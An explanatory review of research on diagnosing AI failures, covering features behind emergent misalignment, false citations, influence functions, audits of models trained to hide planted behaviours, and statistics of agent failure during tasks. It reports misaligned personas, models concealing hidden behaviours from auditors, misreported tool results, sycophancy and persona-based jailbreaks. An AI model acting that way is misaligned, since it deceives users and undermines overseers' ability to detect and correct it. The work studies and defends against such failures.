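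The researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o as it read ordinary text. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, averaged the activity of each feature, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. A rise shows only that a feature changed along with the behaviour, so they then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and graded its answers, adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent. They identified the ten features that most strongly made the original model misaligned. Suppressing these features in the misaligned copies made those copies less misaligned.

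The feature that best controlled misalignment, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that try to defeat a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned in its original training to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens whatever makes wrong answers more likely, including a malicious character. Such a character behaves badly on every subject, so the model's answers also get worse on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover.

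The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were wrong and the misalignment score was still zero. In the mixtures the team tried, misaligned answers first appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was wrong.

Corrective training worked quickly. The team took a copy that had become misaligned by learning insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice brought the figure down to 0.5 per cent, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming. These results fit the explanation but are not a strong test of it, since training on good answers might have helped whatever the cause was. The steering experiments are better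 evidence. The copy retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated training seems to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading without fully removing it.

No single feature inside the network fully explains the misalignment. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering it with a satire feature did reduce its accuracy. None of the misaligned copies behaved quite like a model steered with any one feature.

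Fine-tuning also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the one that weakened most, which is normally active at the start of ChatGPT's answers. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in every misaligned copy. Many of the weakened features could be used to realign a misaligned model, but suppressing them in the original model did little to make it misaligned. They therefore seem to protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature causes it.

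Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning may not reveal the cause of a failure, because the features that change most are not necessarily the ones that matter most. It also requires a good version of the model to compare with the bad one. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) describes a method that needs only the bad version. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected prompts to which a misaligned model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one. For each feature, they multiplied how far its activity was from its average by how sensitive the answer's probability was to that activity. They treated the features for which this product differed most between bad and good answers as suspects. Their list contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the older method's list did.

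The most likely cause was a feature for provocative, over-the-top language. This was also the most likely cause in a second model, which too readily endorsed users' beliefs. Few people would have guessed that the two faults shared a cause, but amplifying the feature in models without these faults raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and undue endorsement by 40.

These features might merely describe misalignment, since they were found by looking at models that already had it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this concern by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model existed, then intervening on them, with matched random directions as a control. The results support the view that fine-tuning draws on something the model had already learned.

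### A made-up citation

Anthropic has also used attribution graphs to explain a smaller and much more common error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model talks to a user. Other features, which respond to familiar names and questions with known answers, suppress the "can't answer" features. Karpathy's name weakly activated these "known answer" features even though the model could not recall a paper. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, the model produced a plausible guess.

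To test this, the team suppressed the "known answer" features in the Karpathy question. The "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. When the team activated the "known answer" features in the Batson question, the model invented a paper. Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found directions for known and unknown names that can make a model refuse questions it could answer, or invent facts about people it doesn't know.

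The diagnosis is incomplete, because getting these effects required changing the features far more than they normally vary. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model refuse a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so other parts of the network must contribute.

They also needed a hunch to get started. An attribution graph shows only active features, but the model gave the false citation because its "can't answer" features were not active enough. The team knew to look for those features because it had compared a question about Jordan with the same question about a made-up name, "Michael Batkin".

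### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Features can explain how a model produces a bad answer, but a developer who wants to prevent the next one may need to know which training examples taught it. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for each of billions of examples, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function:

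influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for all the trained weights and z for one training example. f is the quantity to explain, such as the log probability of the bad answer, and ∇f(θ) lists how fast it changes with each weight. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the example. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the average loss over all the training examples, and its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's gradient into how far the weights would move if the example counted more in training. A positive influence means that this change would raise f.

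For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on a number x is (w − x)²/2. Training sets w to the average, which is 3. To find the influence of the 6 on w itself, take f = w, so ∇f is 1. The curvature H is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3. The training loss is an average over three numbers, so removing the 6 should lower w by a third of 3, to 2.

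Retraining on 1 and 2 in fact gives 1.5. The estimate is off because it assumes that removing one example is a small change, which is untrue when there are only three. With thousands of examples, the error would be tiny in this model, though a real network's loss is much less regular.

The main obstacle is the size of the matrix H, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) did this for four models, each with at least 810 million weights. The patterns of influence varied a great deal with model size, and the researchers were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model whose answers they wanted to explain. They also studied only the original training, so their estimates show which texts helped make an answer possible, but not why the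 finished assistant chose it.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to models trained first on general text and then on a specific task. In one test, preparing the approximation took more than an hour for a model with only about 1.6 million weights.

An influence score is a hypothesis, and retraining is the best way to test it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this for a harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately introduced. OLMo 2, an open model, had picked up the behaviour while being trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire's researchers ranked the pairs by their apparent contribution to the behaviour and selected the top 30,000. They retrained the model once without those pairs and once with their preferred and rejected answers swapped,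 then compared both results with a model retrained on the original data.

The cause may also be a pattern across many training examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) points out that if the requests in a set of coding examples use unusually formal language, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. The paper reports misplaced behaviour in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, and often attributes such behaviour to unbalanced blocks of training data. Every example in such a block may be correct on its own, so a developer who inspected them one at a time could find nothing to remove.

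### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey's team at Anthropic reports that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in these, the team thinks it found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

The replacement model is a rough copy of the original, which is part of the problem. Ameisen's team built one for a small 18-layer test model and another for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

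| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest version | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The best replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only half the time. The test left out easy cases in which the original was more than 80 per cent confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. When the team draws a graph for a particular prompt, it adds "error nodes" so that the output matches the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret those nodes.

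Error nodes cause the most trouble on unusual inputs. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. This seriously limits investigations of failures, since unusual inputs often cause them.

Freezing the attention layers leaves another gap in the graphs. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the choice to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added attention to the graphs.

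Researchers can also misread the graphs. Arithmetic is unusually easy to check, because Ameisen's team could test every pair of two-digit numbers. Yet the team made numerous mistakes when they labeled the addition features from sample texts alone, such as labeling a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels for vaguer ideas, such as kinds of refusal, to be worse.

Training the transcoder takes much more computing for larger models. Ameisen's team estimates that it would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The developer only has to do this once per model and can then study many prompts, but the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

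### Automated audits and faults in released models

Much of the work of reading graphs and testing features is repetitive, so researchers have begun to give it to AI agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 language models that had been trained not to confess the hidden behaviours planted in them. An investigating agent had to find each model's hidden behaviour. Some of its tools read the model's internals, while others only sent the model prompts and read the answers.

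The tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only used prompts. The most effective ones had other models write a wide variety of prompts for the suspect model. Models were also much easier to audit when the researchers had planted the behaviour through synthetic documents rather than demonstrations.

These results count against using interpretability to discover unknown faults, at least with the tools of early 2026. They are less relevant to its value for explaining a fault someone has already noticed, which was the task in the persona and citation studies. Testing a model with prompts also has limits that better prompts can't remove. According to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, Bakman and colleagues proved that a model can pass every behavioural test and still become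 severely misaligned after one harmless update to its weights.

Companies have mostly explained faults in their products without looking inside the network. OpenAI took this approach when ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more often with each release. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. Engineers suspected the training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions. They compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not, and traced the habit to the reward signals.

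Anthropic has gone further in applying interpretability to a commercial model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The behaviours Anthropic examined before release include misreporting tool results and unexpectedly switching languages. Users have complained of similar symptoms caused by faulty servers, so being able to tell whether the cause lies in the weights would be useful even without a full explanation.

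### Whether understanding is catching up

The main reason for optimism is how quickly the methods have moved from toy networks to commercial ones. By 2025 researchers could steer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku with individual features, and a year later Anthropic was using such features to examine its flagship model before release. More people are also working on the problem. *From Interpretability to Control* counts 11 papers on explainability at the 2026 workshop, up from two the year before, though the number of papers doesn't measure success.

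Others think that models are outgrowing the methods for interpreting them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", in a passage quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that researchers cannot yet reliably explain why models produce the outputs they do.

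Anthropic's own figures partly support the pessimists. The replacement model for Haiku had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model, yet its reconstruction error was almost twice as large. Adding features reduced the error in both cases, so a developer could make a replacement more accurate this way, but would have to repeat the work for each new and larger model.

The pessimists are probably right that no one can give a complete account of a large model for now, but an engineer investigating one failure needs much less. Out of 2.1 million features, OpenAI's researchers found ten that did much to control emergent misalignment, and the false citation depended largely on a few groups of features. Yampolskiy's argument gives reason to doubt that failures have such compact causes. But the researchers chose failures that were easy to reproduce, and Lindsey's team calls its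 cases a biased sample. None of these studies measured how many failures the methods could explain in a random sample from a product in use.

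## How the risk of failure changes during a task

An operator who can't explain an agent's failures may still want to know when to expect them. Since 2025, researchers have applied survival analysis to AI agents. This branch of statistics deals with how long things last, and life insurers use it to estimate how long people will live.

The survival S(t) is the chance that no failure has happened by time t. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. For people, the hazard rate is high just after birth, low in childhood and high again in old age.

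The simplest case is a hazard rate that stays at a constant value λ. Divide the time t into n short pieces. The chance of failing in any one piece is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the pieces get shorter. Let h be the time by which half of all attempts have failed. Then e^(−λh) = 1/2, so λ = (ln 2)/h and

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and h is their half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete one hour of work 50 per cent of the time, two hours 25 per cent of the time and three hours 12.5 per cent of the time.

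### One time horizon, several forecasts

The data for such calculations come mostly from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Kwa, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. An agent usually works several times faster than the expert, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent will fail after running for two hours. The horizon can help an operator decide which tasks are too long to give an agent, but not when to check on it during a run.

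METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do each task, and runs each agent on it about six times. It then fits a log-logistic curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's results about as well, with one number to estimate instead of two. Ord explained this by treating a long task as a chain of smaller ones, all of which the agent has to get right. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing each day's work, for example, has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. This also suggested that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

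If the hazard rate is constant, the horizon for any success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon should then be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. That ratio is about a quarter rather than the predicted third, but Ord thought it close enough for such noisy data.

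METR's human testers did not fit the pattern of a constant hazard rate. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6 per cent of the tasks that took 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 per cent.

A later analysis of METR's data changed Ord's mind about the agents too. It used the Weibull curve, which adds a shape k to the half-life formula:

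S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) reported that k was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents probably have no half-life, because their risk of failing falls as they get further into a task.

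Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose three agents all have a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes, but their success rates follow different curves.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 0.87 minutes | 19 minutes | 25% | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 0.19 minutes | 11 minutes | 36% | 25% |
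| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.05 minutes | 9 minutes | 35% | 20% |

Agents whose success rates follow the log-logistic and Weibull curves succeed three or four times as often on four-hour tasks as the agent with a constant hazard rate, but they are less reliable on very short tasks. An operator who can tolerate one failure in a hundred could give the constant-hazard agent tasks that take a person 52 seconds, but the Weibull agent only tasks that take a person about three seconds.

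METR's data cannot show which curve is right. Ord reports that the log-logistic fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long, and therefore calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

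Even the 50 per cent figure is now hard to estimate precisely for the best models, because METR has had few tasks long enough to challenge them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Errors in the human completion times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in these times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change how fast horizons have been doubling.

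### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling risk

In his revision, Ord assumes that the fall in success from short tasks to long ones shows how the risk of failure changes during a task. But METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, and some are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 10 per cent chance of failure in each hour of work, and half are hard, with a 50 per cent chance. The hazard rate is constant within each task. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 90 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones, or 70 per cent overall.

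| Length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

On their own, the overall success rates make the risk seem to have fallen from 30 to 16 per cent an hour, because the mix of successes changes. By four hours, nearly all of them come from easy tasks, where the risk was low all along. Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote in 2025.

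*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that differences in difficulty between tasks can hide how the hazard rate changes within each task. With the right mix of difficulties, tasks with any Weibull shape k equal to or greater than β can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls slightly within each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2). More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, since all three produce the same curve. Zhao also simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard rate, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted k was 0.53, which looks even more like a falling hazard rate than the values that convinced Ord.

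### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty for an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25 per cent of the time if every task is a coin toss, but 50 per cent of the time if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Real agents fall between these two cases. Among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite a more extreme case from a benchmark of retail tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 61 per cent of single attempts and solved 25 per cent of the tasks in all eight attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2 per cent of them (0.61⁸).

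Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate k. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and a run succeeds with probability

p = exp(−Z × t^k)

If the runs are independent, two of them both succeed with probability

p² = exp(−2Z × t^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t)^k)

This is the formula for a single run of a task 2^(1/k) times as long. So two successes on a task of length t are as likely as one success on a task of length 2t if k is 1, or of length 1.41t if k is 2. The last column below shows the effect for an agent with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.8.

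| Risk within each task | k | One run succeeds on a 60-minute task | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slightly | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rises | 2 | 50% | 43% |

More agreement between runs points to a larger k because it means the tasks differ more. Averaging over very different tasks flattens the overall curve, so success within a single task must fall more steeply than that curve.

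The calculation can go wrong if something other than the task makes runs agree. For example, a faulty server might spoil every run launched on the same afternoon, which would make the hazard rate seem to rise when it doesn't. Comparing runs from different days avoids this problem, but runs could still agree for other reasons unrelated to the task.

### Whether a long task begins like a short one

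Even with repeated runs, k describes what happens during a task only if the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a task that takes one hour in total. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data cannot confirm it, because each task has only one length and METR records only whether the agent completed it. Success rates can look the same whether agents do worse on long tasks from the start or the risk rises towards the end.

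Zhao tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments, meaning that the plan of analysis was fixed before the results were known. The models had to work through a chain of sums. They received a starting number x₀ and two lists of numbers, a and b, and calculated

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

at each step. With x₀ = 3, a₁ = 2 and b₁ = 1, for instance, x₁ is 7. The program could check every step, and a chain of 24 steps was identical to the first 24 steps of a chain of 48. In each experiment the model attempted 100 chains eight times at each length.

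| Experiment | Model | Chain lengths | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, at two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Separating the causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

The prefix assumption, that a model's accuracy on the early steps of a task doesn't depend on whether more steps follow, failed every time it was tested. In the pilot, the model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In the replication, Qwen3-8B at its recommended settings had a failure rate on steps 19 to 24 of 1.8 per cent when these were the last steps and 13.4 per cent when more followed.

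A longer chain has longer lists of numbers in the prompt and requires a longer answer. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only 24 values. The longer lists added just 144 tokens to the prompt but lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more values made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop in accuracy, and asking for more values also seemed to matter.

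The hazard rate also rose within runs, at least for some of the chains. If it had been constant, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing the first 24. In the pilot, the model's success rate on 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points below the average of those squares. This comparison uses only runs of the 48-step chains, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

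When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate fell back to that of a short chain. An operator could do the same with a longer job, but would have to check the intermediate result before starting again.

These experiments show that the prefix assumption can be badly wrong, and that the error can change an estimate substantially. In one experiment, Zhao estimated k at 7.45 using only the final results of chains of different lengths, and at 4.20 by following the runs step by step. The models were small and did sums without any tools, so the experiments don't show that METR's agents behave in the same way.

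### METR's data again

Zhao then applied the repeated-runs method to two public releases of METR's results, with 170 and 228 tasks. The analysis assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that long tasks are not inherently easier or harder per minute than short ones, that any link between a task's difficulty and its number of runs does not distort the comparison, and that success follows a log-logistic curve. Interpreting the result as a change in the risk of failure during a task also requires the prefix assumption.

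None of the main estimates showed a clearly falling hazard rate, but many were too uncertain to rule one out. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, Zhao counted those with a 95 per cent interval for k entirely above 1, which would mean a rising hazard rate.

| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs launched at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
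| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row is a reason for caution. METR measured the human times of some tasks and estimated the others, and in the newer release no model had a clearly rising hazard rate on either group alone. This may be only because each group has fewer tasks, which widens the intervals. But combining two groups that differ in other ways can also distort k, and Zhao could not rule this out.

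Zhao reports that an anonymous paper under review at a machine-learning conference independently reached a similar result, with values of k above 1 after correcting for task difficulty. Little evidence therefore remains that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. It is much less certain that they become more likely to fail, because longer tasks may be harder per minute from the start. METR could find out by recording whether each run is still on track at a fixed point and by building a short and a long version of some tasks.

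### Studies that count steps

Mittal (2026) varied the number of steps directly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, testing nine models on four kinds of artificial task. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the best simple description was a constant chance of failure at each step. The chance of success after H steps is then r^H, where r is the chance of getting one step right. In the other eight, the success rate fell more suddenly.

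In the task most like an agent's work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, the success rate at 16 steps would be the square of the success rate at eight.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps if hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
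| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

Three of these four models did much worse at 16 steps than expected under a constant hazard rate. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so there were probably only 15 attempts at each length, but Qwen2.5-72B's drop is too large to be chance. The risk may have risen during the chain, or the longer chain may have been harder from the start. The models are also old, and newer agents keep a simulated business going in Vending-Bench for thousands of messages, so the collapse within 16 steps is weak evidence about newer agents.

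Mittal argues that the hazard rate rises, because average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a long run to 44 per cent in the last third. These averages appear to include steps that came after the first mistake. If mistakes are never corrected, average accuracy falls even when the hazard rate is constant. For example, with a 10 per cent risk at each step, 90 per cent of runs are still correct after one step and 35 per cent after ten.

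The paper's forecasts have a similar problem. Mittal gives an average r of 0.61 and projects 42 per cent success on tasks of eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2 per cent. The higher figure may come from averaging separate forecasts for each model and task. That average would be another mixture, so it would fall much more slowly as tasks get longer than success would under a constant hazard rate.

Mittal and Zhao also report different effects of long inputs, but both results could hold for the same agent. Mittal found that shortening the agent's history made success fall faster as steps were added, and concluded that the number of steps causes the decline, not the amount of text. For Zhao's models, extra text accounted for the largest part of the decline in performance. However, Mittal removed a record that the agent may have needed, while Zhao added numbers irrelevant to the steps being compared.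 An agent may need its own notes and still be distracted by other material.

Khanal and colleagues ran a larger study, with 396 tasks, ten open models and more than 23,000 runs. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them.

| Human time | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

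Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant hazard rate would predict. To show this, they treat a task in the 30-to-120-minute group as four times as long as one in the shortest group. In human minutes it is at least six times as long. Six times the length would give 0.763⁶, or 20 per cent, where the models managed 50.5. By that clock success falls much more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts, and the same runs support the opposite conclusion. (The average also mixes ten models and three kinds of work, which slows the fall further.)

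For some of these tasks, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how difficult the task is for AI. On document processing, the average score, which gave credit for partly finished tasks, barely changed between the shortest and longest tasks, from 0.74 to 0.71. On software tasks, it fell from 0.90 to 0.44. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of that length need 15 to 25. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between METR's two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

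For a given average error rate, correlation concentrates mistakes in fewer runs, so more runs finish without any. Khanal and colleagues get this backwards when they also argue that the success rate falls rapidly because mistakes are correlated, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose each step goes wrong 10 per cent of the time on average. If the steps are independent, ten in a row go right 35 per cent of the time. If instead half the runs never go wrong and the other half go wrong 20 per cent of the time at each step, ten in a row go right 55 per cent of the time.

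Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect the moment when a run breaks down, which would be more useful to an operator than an average. Their detector measures the entropy, or variety, of the agent's last five tool calls and reports a "meltdown" when it rises above 1.711 bits. It flagged 19 per cent of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and none of those by several much weaker models. They suggest that strong models try more ambitious plans and sometimes lose control of them. A simpler explanation is that five calls exceed the threshold whenever they include at least four different tools. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, writes a file and runs a command would do so while working normally. Nobody has yet checked the detector against runs that people have labelled as meltdowns.

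## What testing can show about early and rare failures

Operators also need to know how often a system will fail over months of use across many tasks. For most manufactured products, a plot of failure rate against age is shaped like a bathtub. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, the rate starts high and falls for several weeks to a few months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, then climbs again as materials wear out.

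Manufacturing defects cause many of the early failures, and *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* lists poor workmanship and poor quality control among the reasons for them. The rate falls because the defective units fail first. Imagine 1,000 new chips, 50 of which have a hidden defect that gives them a 50 per cent chance of failing each month, while the other 950 have a 0.1 per cent chance. About 26 chips fail in the first month and about one in the seventh, although no chip has improved. (The same effect can make an agent's hazard rate seem to fall during a task.)

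Manufacturers use this pattern in a process called burn-in. They run every unit for a while before selling it, so that most of the weak ones fail in the factory. Heating the units can shorten the process. For failures caused by chemical reactions, NIST calculates that raising the temperature from 25°C to 125°C speeds up ageing 133 times for one plausible activation energy, and 17,597 times for one twice as large. Engineers can therefore remove bad chips without knowing what is wrong with them, but they need to know the cause to work out how many years of normal use a week of testing at high temperature represents.

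### Software that fails early without wearing out

Burn-in makes sense for the processors in an AI cluster but not for the model that runs on them. Every copy of a program has the same faults, so there are no weak copies for burn-in to remove. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains that software faults are present from the start and that failures occur when particular inputs reach them. If neither the program nor the way people use it changes, its failure rate stays the same, and this is also true of a language model with fixed weights.

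New software tends to fail soon after release because use suddenly increases. If one request in a million triggers a failure, a test of 10,000 requests has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. At the same rate, a service that handles a billion requests will produce about 1,000 such failures. Lowering the rate requires finding and fixing the faults.

Engineers describe this improvement with reliability growth models. In 1964 J. T. Duane noticed that the total number of failures in tests of aircraft accessories rose along a straight line when plotted against test time, with both on logarithmic scales. The Crow-AMSAA model, which the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes as the standard model in US defence purchasing, turns this into a formula for the expected number of failures by test time t:

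N(t) = λt^β

Here λ sets the scale and β the shape. The failure rate at time t is λβt^(β−1), so it falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1 and rises if β is above 1. With λ = 2 and β = 0.5, the model gives these figures:

| Hours of testing | Failures so far | Average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 hours |
| 400 | 40 | 20 hours |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 hours |

Doubling the time between failures takes four times as much testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report similar figures for a real command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.7. Progress slows because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In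 some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

### When a new model replaces the old one

A growth curve can serve as a forecast only if future changes resemble past ones. The National Research Council notes that growth models generally assume that nothing changes between tests except improvements to the design. The classic Jelinski-Moranda software model also assumes that programmers fix each fault immediately and never introduce new ones, according to *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025).

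Training a new model breaks these assumptions, because every weight may change. The new model may lose some of the old one's faults, keep others and gain new ones. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was meant to improve the model but made it more sycophantic, and no growth curve fitted to earlier versions would have predicted that.

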